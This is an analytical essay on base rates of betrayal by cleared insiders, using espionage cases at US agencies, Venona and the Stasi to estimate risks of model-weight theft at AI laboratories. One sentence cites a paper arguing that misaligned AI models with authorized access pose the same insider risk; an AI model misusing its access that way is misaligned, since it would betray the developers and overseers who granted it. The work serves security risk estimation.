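# Base rates of malicious insiders among cleared and trusted personnel

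## What a rate of betrayal measures

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's information, systems or premises. Intelligence agencies, weapons contractors, chip designers and AI laboratories all depend on insiders, and occasionally one of them sells a secret, leaks it or takes it to a competitor. The owner of a secret wants to know how often this happens and, if a thousand people can copy the secret, how likely it is that at least one of them will betray it within a year or within five.

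A rate of betrayal is the number of betrayals per person per year of access. Using the rate takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but defining its terms is harder because people who publish figures on insiders mean different things by "insider".

### Insiders, clearances and model weights

*Defining Insider Threats*, an explainer from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts as an insider anyone who "has or had" authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. This official US definition covers contractors, vendors and repair staff, as well as people who have left. Former staff matter for some secrets, since an engineer can remember a design, but current access matters most when the secret has to be copied as a file.

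The official definition of "insider threat" also covers people who mean no harm. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them (by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, for example), from people who make mistakes, such as mistyping an email address, and from those who act on purpose, for gain or out of a grievance. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020), a presentation from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise covers harm that insiders do "either maliciously or unintentionally", and it classifies an outsider's break-in through a phishing email as unintentional. Under that scheme, the same total can include an employee whose account was hijacked by a hacker and an engineer who sells blueprints.

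A malicious insider, by contrast, deliberately misuses access. Even this narrower category is mixed. Theis lists sabotage, theft of intellectual property, fraud, espionage, and disclosures by people who believed the information should be public. A clerk who pads the payroll is a malicious insider, but the rate of payroll fraud is of little use to someone protecting secrets. Published rates cover human insiders, although Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that AI models with authorized access now pose the same kind of risk.

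Much of the evidence on betrayal concerns people with a security clearance, a government finding that a person may see classified information. The three levels in the United States are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. TS/SCI means a Top Secret clearance with added access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, mostly intelligence sources and methods. Many people hold a clearance that their current job doesn't require. Those who currently use their clearance to see classified information are "in access", and they are the ones who could steal it.

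An AI laboratory's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. RAND (2024) explains that weights attract thieves because they embody everything used to train the model. For a leading model, that means enormous computing power (a reported $78 million worth for GPT-4), large amounts of data and many refinements of method. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

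An access holder is a person who could copy the weights using access already granted. A laboratory can partly control how many access holders it has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that building a large model takes so many teams that it leaves "many people with access to the model weights". Some of the experts RAND interviewed held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the "low tens"; others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also notes that most work with a model does not require being able to read the full weights, so a laboratory can put a restricted interface between its researchers and the file. But according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a foreign intelligence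 service.

### From cases to a probability

A person-year is one person holding access for one year, so 500 people with access for two years make 1,000 person-years. The observed rate is then

observed rate = known cases ÷ person-years of access

Some cases never come to light. If the detection fraction is the share of all cases that ever become known, then

true rate = observed rate ÷ detection fraction

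And for a group of n people over T years,

chance of at least one betrayal = 1 − exp(−rate × n × T)

The product inside the brackets, without the minus sign, is the expected number of betrayals. If betrayals happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of none is exp(−expected number). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of one or more.

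Here is an example with invented numbers. An agency gives 500,000 people access for ten years, or 5 million person-years, and learns of 30 spies in that time. The observed rate is 6 per million person-years. If only a third of spies ever become known, the true rate is 18 per million. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 access holders, and assume that they behave like the agency's staff, which is a large assumption. The expected number of betrayals over five years is 0.000018 × 1,000 × 5 = 0.09, and the chance of at least one is 8.6%. Using the observed rate, which leaves out undiscovered cases, would give 3%.

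While the expected number of betrayals is small, the chance of at least one is nearly equal to it, and doubling the staff nearly doubles the risk. As the expected number grows, the chance rises more slowly. A rate ten times as high, 180 per million, would give the same laboratory a 59% chance, and a rate a hundred times as high would make betrayal almost certain. An error of a factor of two in the rate is therefore tolerable for most purposes, but an error of a factor of ten can change what the laboratory ought to do.

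The formula does not require everyone to be equally tempted, because individual rates add up and the average can be used. It depends more on betrayals being independent. CISA describes collusive threats, in which one or more insiders work with an outsider, and a spy who recruits a colleague also breaks the assumption of independence. If every betrayal in the example came as one of a pair, the laboratory would still expect 0.09 betrayals, but the chance of having any would drop to 4.4%, because any laboratory with traitors would have at least two.

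Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. He assumes that a leak by any one member is enough to expose the conspiracy and that each member has the same small yearly chance of leaking. He also caps the group's combined rate at one leak a year. The cap makes no practical difference for a thousand people with rates like those above, but it matters for very large groups. With a million members and a yearly leak rate of about 4 per million, the formula above gives a 98% chance of exposure within a year, while his gives 63%.

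His first version was also wrong for groups whose size changes. He multiplied the elapsed time by the rate for the number of conspirators left at the end, so the calculated chance that the conspiracy had already been exposed could fall as conspirators died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published about five weeks later, adds up the rate over time instead, which leaves the results for groups of constant size unchanged. The same correction applies to a growing laboratory. A laboratory that has 200 access holders in its first year and adds 200 each year accumulates 3,000 person-years in five years, while multiplying its final headcount by five would give 5,000. At 18 betrayals per million person-years, its chance of a betrayal over those five years is 5.3%.

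### Starting to spy and being a spy

All these rates count people who start. A different question is how many people are spying at a given moment, and the answer can be much larger. Epidemiologists know the distinction as incidence and prevalence. When numbers are roughly steady, the two are linked by a simple product:

spies at a given moment = starts per year × average length of a spying career in years

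If 18 people per million start spying each year and they spy for an average of five years, about 90 in every million are active spies on any given day. If they spied for an average of twenty years, the figure would be 360, even though each person's chance of starting in a given year would be the same.

Which of the two measures a laboratory should use depends on the secret it protects. A thief may need to copy a set of weights only once, which can take a single evening, so the rate of starts matters most. An agency that produces new secrets every week has to worry about the spies already working inside it. If the laboratory in the example took over 1,000 staff from such an agency, where spying careers averaged five years, it should expect 0.09 spies among them on the first day and another 0.09 starts over the next five years. The chance of having at least one spy during that time is then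 about 16%, roughly double the earlier figure.

Long-running betrayals also distort measured rates. Pistillo and colleagues note that some insiders, such as Robert Hanssen of the FBI, hid what they were doing for decades. The people arrested in any one year may therefore have started in many different earlier years. If the workforce has doubled since then, dividing this year's arrests by this year's headcount gives about half the right rate. Recent years tend to show few cases because investigators have not yet had time to find the people who started in them. A count of spies active at a given moment also over-represents those who spy for longer, since a person who spies for twenty years is twenty times as likely to be included as one who spies for a single year.

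### When the count is zero

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. This lack of cases puts an upper limit on the rate but doesn't show that it is zero.

The usual tool is the rule of three, which comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication: after n operations without one, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 3/n, provided that n is above 30. For betrayals, put N person-years in place of the operations. If the rate were r, the chance of seeing no case in N person-years would be exp(−r × N). That chance falls to 5% when r × N reaches about 3, so any rate above 3/N would have produced at least one case with a probability above 95%. (This is a one-sided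 limit. The two-sided interval in *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, a paper on neurological disease, would put the upper end at about 3.7/N.)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 people across all the leading laboratories could have copied weights in each of three years. That makes 6,000 person-years, and if no thefts were known, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/6,000, or 500 per million person-years. This bound is weak. If the true rate were 18 per million, as in the earlier example, and every theft came to light, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing no cases. Lowering the upper bound to 18 per million would take about 167,000 person-years without a case.

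A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any report of zero events how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The bound, like a rate, has to be divided by the detection fraction. If only a third of weight thefts become known, the bound rises from 500 to 1,500 per million.

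Even the count of zero is disputable. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A leak is not necessarily a theft, or the work of someone employed by the developer. But if one of these cases did belong in the count, the 3 in the rule would become about 4.7.

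### Three ways a figure misleads

A published rate can include the wrong people, use the wrong population as its denominator, or make no allowance for undiscovered cases. Grimes's estimates have all three problems. He took three secrets that insiders had exposed: the PRISM surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US health officials left infected men untreated, and bad forensic science at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for the yearly rate per person.

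His model covers accidental slips as well as deliberate leaks, and the exposures he used came from whistleblowers. Few people would call Peter Buxtun, who revealed the Tuskegee study, a malicious insider. Buxtun's willingness to speak is poor evidence of how often engineers sell designs to a foreign government.

The choice of population distorts the rate even more. PRISM yields a rate of about 4 per million and the FBI laboratory about 245 per million, roughly sixty times as high. Grimes counts both secrets as lasting six years, so the whole gap comes from dividing by 30,000 people for PRISM and 500 for the FBI. The 30,000 is the entire staff of the NSA. Grimes concedes that far fewer are likely to have known of the program, but he chose the large number because he wanted a lower limit. For a laboratory of 1,000 access holders over five years, the lower rate would mean a 2% chance of betrayal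 and the higher one 71%. Anyone who uses the PERSEREC espionage database, a record of Americans caught spying, must similarly choose whether to divide by everyone with a clearance or only by those with actual access to classified information.

Undiscovered cases are the hardest to correct for, and they can bias a rate in either direction. Grimes could use only secrets that came out, so his rates are probably too high for secrets in general. In espionage, the observed rate is too low because some betrayals stay hidden. Some of these are hidden only from the public. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They were describing state operations in general, most of which need no insider, but an agency or a company can also keep quiet about a disloyal employee. A detection fraction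 for public data therefore has to account for both discovery and disclosure. If organizations discover half of their malicious insiders and disclose two thirds of those, an outside researcher sees one case in three.

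## Betrayal inside the CIA, FBI and NSA

Most people with a security clearance know little that a foreign intelligence service would pay for. An aircraft mechanic may need a clearance just to enter a hangar, while a CIA officer may know the names of dozens of informants. An average over millions of clearance holders gives both the same weight. If valuable secrets tempt people or attract recruiters, the intelligence agencies should have a higher rate of betrayal than the government as a whole.

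*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) lists 209 people from the PERSEREC database who committed espionage or related offences. Of these, 87 started between 1980 and 2015 while holding a clearance. If an average of 3.5 million people held clearances over those 36 years, the government-wide rate was about 0.7 new offenders per million person-years.

Herbig's figures suggest that betrayal is more common among people with more valuable access. Fifty-seven of the 87 held a Top Secret or TS/SCI clearance. If a quarter to a third of all clearance holders were at that level, their rate of betrayal was four to six times that of people cleared only for Secret or Confidential. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of agency, so it is a useful check on the agency figures below.

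### Three convictions at the FBI

The fullest calculation is possible for the FBI, because the government publishes the number of FBI special agents, the investigators who make up a little under half the bureau's staff. Courts have convicted three special agents of spying for Moscow: Richard Miller, Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen.

Miller, arrested in 1984, was the first FBI member indicted for espionage, according to the Defense Human Resources Activity. He had given documents to a Soviet agent who was also his lover. ClearanceJobs (2021) recounts that his first jury split 10 to 2 for conviction and his second found him guilty. An appeals court overturned that verdict in 1989 over polygraph evidence, and a third trial later ended in conviction. A count of convictions at the end of 1989 would therefore have missed him. Pitts began selling secrets in 1987. While working in the FBI's security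 office, he passed on information about colleagues under reinvestigation.

TRAC's *Growth in FBI Intelligence Officers Compared to Other Federal Staff* (2002) gives the number of FBI agents for each year from 1992 to 2001, which adds up to about 108,000 agent-years. For 1980 to 1991, the Department of Justice's *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget 1975–2003* gives total positions but not agents. If agents filled the same share of positions as in the following decade, about 45%, the earlier period would have had 113,000 agent-years.

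Later figures come from scattered official counts. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 11,248 FBI staff with authority to make arrests and carry firearms in 2002, nearly all of them agents. The FBI (2004) reported 12,156 agents, and the Department of Justice reported 13,999 for 2013. Interpolating between such counts and assuming 14,000 agents in 2014 and 2015 adds another 182,000 agent-years.

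Three convictions in about 400,000 agent-years is a rate of 7.5 per million agent-years, roughly eleven times the government-wide rate. But the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 22 per million, so the rate could be as little as 2 times or as much as 30 times the government-wide one.

The timing of the cases makes the FBI rate more uncertain. Hanssen first sold secrets in 1979, so counting only spies who started since 1980 leaves two cases, or 5 per million agent-years. No special agent on Herbig's list started spying after 1987, although the FBI accumulated about 330,000 agent-years between 1988 and 2015. The rule of three puts the upper limit for that period at 9 per million, which is compatible with both the longer-run figure of 7.5 and the government-wide average. If the rate had been constant since 1979, the chance of all three starting by 1987 would be under 1%. Espionage may have been unusually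 common in the late Cold War, or investigators may not yet have found some of the later spies.

The rate also depends on the population chosen. The FBI's whole staff accumulated roughly 930,000 person-years over the 36 years. Herbig's list adds three cases from the rest of the staff to the three agents: Douglas Tsou, a translator who passed information to Taiwan, and two contractors who leaked, Shamai Leibowitz and Donald Sachtleben. Six cases in 930,000 person-years is a rate of 6.5 per million person-years, close to the figure for agents alone. Dividing only the three agents by the whole staff's person-years gives 3.2 per million, but that leaves out the other three cases.

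### Access and motive in three cases

Aldrich Ames held a senior counterintelligence post in the CIA's Soviet division. According to *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017), he betrayed every source that the CIA and FBI had inside Russia, and at least ten of those people were executed. Ames wanted money, but his access also gave him a reason to betray every Soviet informant, since any of them might hear of a leak and report it to the CIA.

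Hanssen was also a counterintelligence specialist. He sold secrets during three periods: to Soviet military intelligence from 1979 to 1981, to the KGB from 1985 to 1991, and to its Russian successor from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. He knew which Soviet officials worked for the Americans and how the FBI ran its double agents. The FBI stated on his arrest that he had volunteered to spy. The Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury Indicts Hanssen* (2001) reported that the indictment called for him to hand over $1.4 million.

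In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of documents about the agency's surveillance because he wanted the public to know about it, not to make a sale. Major and Oleson nevertheless list Russia, where he fled, as the country he spied for. Herbig classes him as a leaker and discusses him at length, but does not include him among the 209. His case shows that the price a foreign service would pay for a secret doesn't fully measure the temptation to disclose it, since some people want to make secrets public.

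### The other agencies

Counting cases by agency takes a lot of work because Herbig's list labels both a CIA officer and a State Department secretary "Civilian". Major and Oleson name the employer in the best-known cases, and the employers in the other cases come from the prosecutions.

Seven people who had worked for the CIA began their betrayal between 1980 and 2015: Sharon Scranage, Edward Howard, Ames, Virginia Baynes, Harold Nicholson, Douglas Groat and John Kiriakou. Counting arrests since 1980 would add David Barnett, Larry Chin and Karl Koecher, who all started earlier, and would overstate the rate of starts by more than 40%. The NSA had three cases: Ronald Pelton, Snowden and Kenneth Ford, a computer specialist whom a jury convicted in 2005 of unlawfully possessing classified documents. Herbig includes Ford but lists the intended recipient as unknown.

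These agencies are famous partly because people betrayed them, so the comparison should also include less well-known agencies. The State Department had cases involving Kendall Myers and Marta Velazquez, who both spied for Cuba, as well as Geneva Jones, Donald Keyser, and two contractors, Stephen Kim and Bryan Underwood. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had cases involving Ana Montes, Frederick Hamilton and Ronald Montaperto.

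Start dates are not always reliable. Herbig lists Montes as starting in 1980, but in the accompanying account Velazquez recruited her after they met in 1984. Myers began working for Cuba in about 1979 but did not take his cleared job at the State Department until 1985, so he is counted here from 1985.

Headcounts are harder to find than names. SecurityWeek reported that a secret budget leaked by Snowden put the CIA's workforce at 21,575 in 2013, more than 25% higher than a decade earlier. That implies at most about 17,300 in 2003, and 18,000 is a plausible average for the whole period. For the NSA, the table uses Grimes's assumption of 30,000 staff. The figures for State (20,000) and the DIA (10,000) are round assumptions.

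| Workforce | Cases, 1980–2015 | Person-years | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, all staff | 6 | 930,000 | 6.5 | 2.4–14 |
| CIA | 7 | 650,000 | 11 | 4.3–22 |
| NSA | 3 | 1,080,000 | 2.8 | 0.6–8.1 |
| State Department | 6 | 720,000 | 8.3 | 3.1–18 |
| DIA | 3 | 360,000 | 8.3 | 1.7–24 |
| All five | 25 | 3,740,000 | 6.7 | 4.3–9.9 |

The intervals account only for chance variation in small counts. They don't account for errors in the headcounts, which could easily be a third too high or too low, or for people who started before 2015 but were discovered later. One more such case at the CIA would raise its rate by 1.5 per million.

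Contractors are another weak point in these estimates. *'Black Budget' Revealed* (Common Dreams, 2013) reports that the 16 intelligence agencies had 107,035 employees in the leaked budget. The Washington Times (2013) noted that this total included 21,800 contract staff but left out tens of thousands of other contractors supporting the agencies. A rate is too high if it counts Snowden as a case but omits most people in jobs like his from the population. The omission matters because contractors made up 21% of the people in Herbig's database who started after 1990.

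These figures are too uncertain to rank the agencies. The NSA's rate may be low partly because some of its spies are counted under the armed forces, and its headcount is the roughest of the published ones. Herbig lists Robert Lipka, who sold NSA secrets in the 1960s, under the Army, while Major and Oleson call him an NSA employee. Even if the NSA shared the combined rate of 6.7 per million, it would have a 7% chance of showing three cases or fewer, and such a result is less surprising when the NSA is singled out for having the lowest rate of five agencies.

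Four of the 25 (Howard, Groat, Kiriakou and Pelton) no longer had access when their betrayal began and relied on memory. Pelton, for instance, described how the NSA tapped Soviet undersea cables. Such cases don't count for a secret that has to be copied as a file, and excluding them lowers the CIA's rate to 6.2 per million and the NSA's to 1.9.

### How much of the excess is real

Choosing an agency because of its scandals can manufacture a high rate out of nothing. The 3.5 million clearance holders would fill about 310 groups the size of the FBI's agent force. If everyone had the same rate of 0.7 per million, any one group would have only a 0.3% chance of producing three or more cases in 36 years. But the chance that at least one of the 310 groups would do so is about 60%. The FBI's three convictions are therefore weak evidence on their own, unless one had reason to single out the FBI beforehand.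 (Its access to the identities of Soviet informants is such a reason, though it is easier to see in hindsight.)

Pooling the five workforces gives a much stronger test. To match the rules used for the 87 cleared offenders, the pooled count excludes the four people without current access, Snowden, and Hanssen, who started spying in 1979. The remaining 19 make up 22% of the 87, though the five workforces made up only about 3% of clearance holders. Their pooled rate is 5.1 per million (interval 3.1 to 7.9), seven times the average. At the average rate, the five would have produced between two and three cases, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in a billion.

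Adding State and the DIA did not lower the rate, which should have fallen if it was high only because the first agencies were picked for their famous spies. But State and the DIA were not a blind choice either, because Myers and Montes are well known to anyone who studies espionage. A harsher test is to add all the other employees of the 16 intelligence agencies, about 45,000 people, and assume that none of them ever spied. The rate then falls to 3.5 per million, still about five times the average.

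A more serious objection is that these agencies may catch a larger share of their spies because they expect spies and look for them. Help Net Security's *Detailed US intelligence community's $52.6 billion budget leaked* reports that even before Snowden's leaks, the agencies had planned to investigate some 4,000 people with high-level clearances. If they catch twice as large a share of their spies as the rest of the government does, the sevenfold gap in observed rates corresponds to a 3.5-fold gap in true rates.

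The agencies have been slow to find their spies, however. Major and Oleson calculate that 32% of American spies are stopped before they steal anything or within a year, and 77% within ten years. Ames and Pitts each lasted about nine years, Montes about 17, Hanssen 22 with interruptions, and Myers about 30. Investigators needed help from a former KGB officer to expose Hanssen. Slow discovery doesn't rule out eventually detecting a higher fraction of spies, but it makes a much higher fraction hard to believe.

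The average also needs correcting because it includes people who hold a clearance but don't have access to classified information, while nearly everyone at the CIA or NSA does have access. If two thirds of clearance holders across the government have access, the average rises from 0.7 to about 1 per million, and the gap narrows from a factor of seven to a little under five. Herbig describes an influx in the 1980s of young military would-be spies who often got nowhere. Excluding such failed attempts would widen the gap, because it would lower the average more than the agencies' rate.

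Small, heavily targeted workforces very probably have a higher rate of betrayal than clearance holders in general. The uncorrected ratio between the two rates is seven, though chance alone could have put it anywhere from four to eleven. Correcting for both access and a twofold advantage in detection reduces the ratio to a little over two. Four or five is a reasonable central estimate, and anything from two to ten is credible.

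## Spies who were not caught at the time

The fraction of spies who are detected is the least certain term in any estimate of the true rate. The careers of known spies provide a little evidence about it, but better evidence comes from two foreign services whose secrets later came out: Soviet intelligence in the 1940s and the East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi.

### How long spies last

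Of the 209 offenders on Herbig's list, 54 never managed to pass any information. Of the 155 who did, 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for five years or more.

Herbig finds it heartening that long spying careers have become less common. Careers of five years or more make up 37% of the group who started before 1980, 26% of those who started in the 1980s, and 18% of those who started later. Much of this decline has little to do with catching working spies sooner. Investigators intercepted 39% of the 1980s group before they passed anything, which lowers the share of long careers. Among people who did pass information, 40% of the earliest group and 42% of the 1980s group lasted at least five years. The share fell to 25% in the latest group, but the data end in 2015, so nobody who started in 2012 could have reached five years. Anyone who started in 1995 and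 was still spying undetected is also missing from the list.

These durations allow a rough estimate of how much slow discovery lowers the count. If about 36% of successful spies last at least five years, and the yearly chance that a career ends is constant, the average career lasts about five years. At any moment, about five years' worth of new spies would therefore be hidden. In a 36-year record such as the one from 1980 to 2015, they would make up about 14% of all the spies who started in that period, and including them would raise the rate by about a sixth.

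The delay before discovery can be much longer than the career. According to Military.com's guide *Be Aware*, Robert Lipka was arrested 30 years after he left the NSA and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence. If discovery takes ten years on average instead of five, the correction grows to a little over a third.

Even the larger correction covers only spies whom someone will find one day. The durations can't reveal how many others there are. Suppose that in each year of spying there is a chance *h* that investigators catch the spy and a chance *q* that he stops for some other reason, such as retirement, a transfer or a loss of nerve. Suppose also that he is safe once he stops. Then, for small yearly chances,

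average career of a caught spy = 1 ÷ (h + q)

share of spies ever caught = h ÷ (h + q)

An average career of five years implies that a spy's annual risk of arrest and annual chance of stopping add up to about 20%. If the whole 20% is the risk of arrest, investigators eventually catch every spy. If the risk of arrest is 5% and the chance of stopping is 15%, they catch only a quarter. The careers of caught spies have the same distribution of lengths in both cases, so Herbig's durations are as consistent with a detection rate of 25% as with one of 100%.

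### How investigators find spies

*Be Aware* lists four main ways spies are discovered: American sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence, tips from friends or spouses, and the spy's own mistakes. The inside sources, who may be defectors or officers secretly working for the United States, led to about half of the arrests of Americans with a clearance. Even a careful spy has little protection against them, because the information comes from the people who handle the spy's reports.

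Routine counterintelligence mostly catches beginners. The FBI knows many of the foreign intelligence officers in the United States and watches where they work. Herbig recounts that the FBI noticed Randy Jeffries's visits when he carried classified pages to the Soviet Military Office in the 1980s. Its agents then posed as Soviets, invited him to a hotel to discuss payment, and arrested him. *Be Aware* reports that, over a 20-year period, 26% of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage had not yet done any damage and 47% were in their first year of spying. A spy who gets through that first stage may go undetected until someone on the other side reveals the spying.

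Luck also affects which spies are caught. In 2001, Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, sent the planned route of his battle group to a jihadist website in London. During an unrelated British investigation, a raid on the home of the website's founder turned up the plan on a floppy disk. That disk, some emails and a former roommate's account led to Abujihaad's arrest in 2007. Without the British investigation, he might never have appeared in any database.

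The even split between inside sources and everything else allows a rough calculation. Let *a* be the chance that an inside source would expose a given spy. If the other methods together have the same chance of catching him, and the two work independently, then

detection fraction = 1 − (1 − a)²

Investigators find 56% of spies if *a* is a third, 36% if it is a fifth, and 19% if it is a tenth. Outsiders don't know *a*, which depends on how thoroughly American intelligence has penetrated each foreign service. Where American intelligence has no source in a service, investigators have only the other methods, and the 56% drops to 33%.

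Cold War experience is an uncertain guide to the present because the recipients of the information have changed. Herbig finds that 83% of the attempts and transmissions by the earliest group went to the Soviet Union or its Eastern European allies, compared with 13% for people who started after 1990. China is now the largest single recipient, and sources in Moscow don't help identify people who spy for it.

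### The Venona cables

Venona, an American program to decipher Soviet cables, began on 1 February 1943, according to *The Venona Story* (Benson 2019). The colonel who ordered it wanted to know whether Stalin was negotiating a separate peace with Germany, according to *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr 2017). The codebreakers instead found reports from Soviet intelligence officers, which they could read because the Soviets had misused a cipher that should have been unbreakable. The program is valuable for estimating detection rates because nobody selected the cables on suspicion of particular Americans, so it exposed careful spies as well as careless ones.

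Haynes and Klehr count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Investigators could identify fewer than half of them, and the rest, nearly 200, were known only by cover names. Major and Oleson are therefore mistaken when they write that Venona revealed all 349 by name. Those never identified include "Quantum", apparently a scientist of some standing, who supplied atomic secrets, and "Source No. 19", who was senior enough to meet privately with Churchill and Roosevelt.

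Very few of the 349 stood trial. Haynes and Klehr name six who were prosecuted: Judith Coplon, Julius Rosenberg, David Greenglass, Klaus Fuchs, Jack Soble and Robert Soblen. (Britain prosecuted Fuchs. Ethel Rosenberg would make a seventh, and the diplomat Alger Hiss went to prison only for perjury.) Six is 1.7% of 349, so a researcher who relied on these prosecutions would have had to multiply the count by 58 to reach 349. Even 349 may be too low, since the codebreakers read only a fraction of the traffic. Drawing on several archives, Major and Oleson give a total of 541 Soviet agents between 1940 and 1950, and they cite KGB files that suggest as many as 1,000 sources.

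A multiplier of 58 would still be misleading for insiders, because a "covert relationship" can mean carrying messages or introducing a friend to a Soviet officer, neither of which requires access to secrets. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence who confessed to the FBI in 1945, named more than 80 agents, of whom 27 worked for the government. If the same share of the 349 worked for the government, there were about 118 government insiders. At most four of the six defendants belong in that group: Coplon, Greenglass, Fuchs and Rosenberg, who had worked for the Army. At most about one in 30 of the insiders was therefore a defendant.

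Prosecution is also a much stricter test than discovery. The FBI learned from Venona about Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviets more valuable information than Greenglass did. Hall withstood interrogation, and the cables were too secret to use in court, so he was not prosecuted. Counting the people Bentley named better shows what the FBI could discover without codebreaking. If all 80 were among the 349, she exposed 23% of them. With the larger totals of 541 and 1,000, the share is 15% and 8%. These figures imply that there were roughly 4 to 12 times as many spies as this one defector exposed. Including those exposed by other defectors, such as Whittaker Chambers, would lower that multiplier somewhat.

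Spies inside the two governments also protected one another. Major and Oleson describe how Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, warned Moscow as soon as the FBI told the British about Bentley. The Soviets suspended their network, and the FBI found none of the people she had named still spying. Lauchlin Currie, an assistant to President Roosevelt, warned the KGB of an FBI investigation into Gregory Silvermaster, who was able to keep running his spy ring. An estimate that assumes each spy's risk of discovery is independent would not account for this effect.

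### West Germans who worked for the Stasi

Herbstritt (2017), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, estimates that about 3,000 West Germans and West Berliners worked for the Stasi in the late 1980s, and about 12,000 over 40 years. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi archive, treats both figures as minimums. It attributes 1,550 of the agents active in 1989, and about 6,000 of the total, to the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, the HV A.

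These figures are consistent. Twelve thousand agents over 40 years is about 300 new ones a year, so with 3,000 active at once, the average career must have lasted about ten years. The HV A's own figures also give about ten years. The Stasi-Mediathek reports that informants, most of them in East Germany, typically served for six to ten years or longer.

The totals are nevertheless extrapolations, because the HV A destroyed nearly all of its archive in the first half of 1990. Lampe, in a review of the later prosecutions, calls the Stasi's spying on West Germany sparsely documented. One surviving set of HV A records, known as Rosenholz, is easy to misuse because its index cards cover anyone in whom the HV A took an interest. Baltic Worlds reports that the cards list 133,000 West Germans and 24,000 West Berliners, about 26 times the estimated number of HV A agents. DW reported that Marianne Birthler,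 then head of the Stasi archive, told a Berlin newspaper that many of the people listed were relatives, colleagues or friends of spies.

Even Herbstritt's total of 12,000 includes many people who were not insiders. Besides classic spies, it counts petty criminals, informers who watched particular addresses, and businessmen who smuggled technology to the East. West German investigators were probably more interested in agents with access to government secrets than in someone who watched a house, so the fraction of the whole group that was detected may understate the fraction for insiders.

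West Germany did catch some of these people before 1990. TIME's *Mischa Meets His Match* reported that a single counterintelligence dragnet had caught 81 "key" East German agents, along with many minor ones, in less than two years. Catching 81 such agents every year for 40 years would have meant 3,240 arrests. That rate is generous because it treats the results of a special effort lasting more than a year as a normal year's work. A quarter of that rate, which is only a guess, would have meant 810 arrests. These totals are 54% and 14% of the HV A's 6,000 agents.

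After reunification, prosecutors investigated about 3,000 West Germans for working for the Stasi and charged about 500. Time limits ruled out older cases, so most of those charged had been active until the late 1980s. About 3,000 West Germans were working for the Stasi at the end, so even if courts convicted everyone charged, they convicted only about one in six.

The true number of convictions was lower, since some cases ended without a verdict. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Aufarbeitung der deutsch-deutschen Spionage* (1999) reports that the federal prosecutor charged 13 people from 1996 to 1998. Four proceedings ended in final convictions, all of West Germans, and one defendant avoided a verdict by making a payment. The courts acquitted no one he had charged. According to Marxen's *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht* (2007), the last trial over East German wrongs of any kind ended in 2005,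 so the number of convictions is no longer growing.

The ratio of one in six measures something different from the arrests before 1990, because by the 1990s the Stasi no longer existed to protect its agents. By then prosecutors had investigated roughly as many West Germans as had been active agents in 1989, so most of the shortfall was people who were suspected but never charged. A database built from court cases would have missed at least five in six of these people, no matter how many the investigators knew about.

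### Whether the archives are typical

Both archives come from unusual settings. Major and Oleson note that the United States gave up counterintelligence in 1924 and did not resume it until the late 1930s. In 1939, Roosevelt dismissed a warning about Soviet agents in his administration as "absurd". The government let its wartime vetting rules lapse after the war, and comprehensive vetting began only when President Truman ordered it in March 1947. West Germany shared a language and many family ties with East Germany, which was spying on it.

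The spies were also unusual. Almost all of the Soviet sources were Communists or sympathizers, according to Major and Oleson. The historian Athan Theoharis, in his chapter *The Soviet Espionage Threat*, also accepts the cables as conclusive evidence that American Communists were willing to spy. Herbstritt found that most of the roughly 500 West Germans whom prosecutors charged had started out of some kind of conviction, and only about 15% purely for money.

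A country with ten times as many spies could still catch the same share of them, unless they overwhelmed the investigators or were harder to catch. Both were probably true in the 1940s. A convinced Communist recruited by a friend has no unexplained money and no need to approach an embassy. By contrast, 39% of Herbig's 1980s group began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the embassies they were likely to choose. The detection fraction for American volunteers of that kind is probably higher than the archives suggest.

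The two archives deserve a lot of weight because they cover the only periods that anyone could check, although that doesn't make them typical. A foreign service's list of agents becomes available when its codes fail, its state collapses or an officer leaves with the files. No comparable archive is open for Chinese intelligence today.

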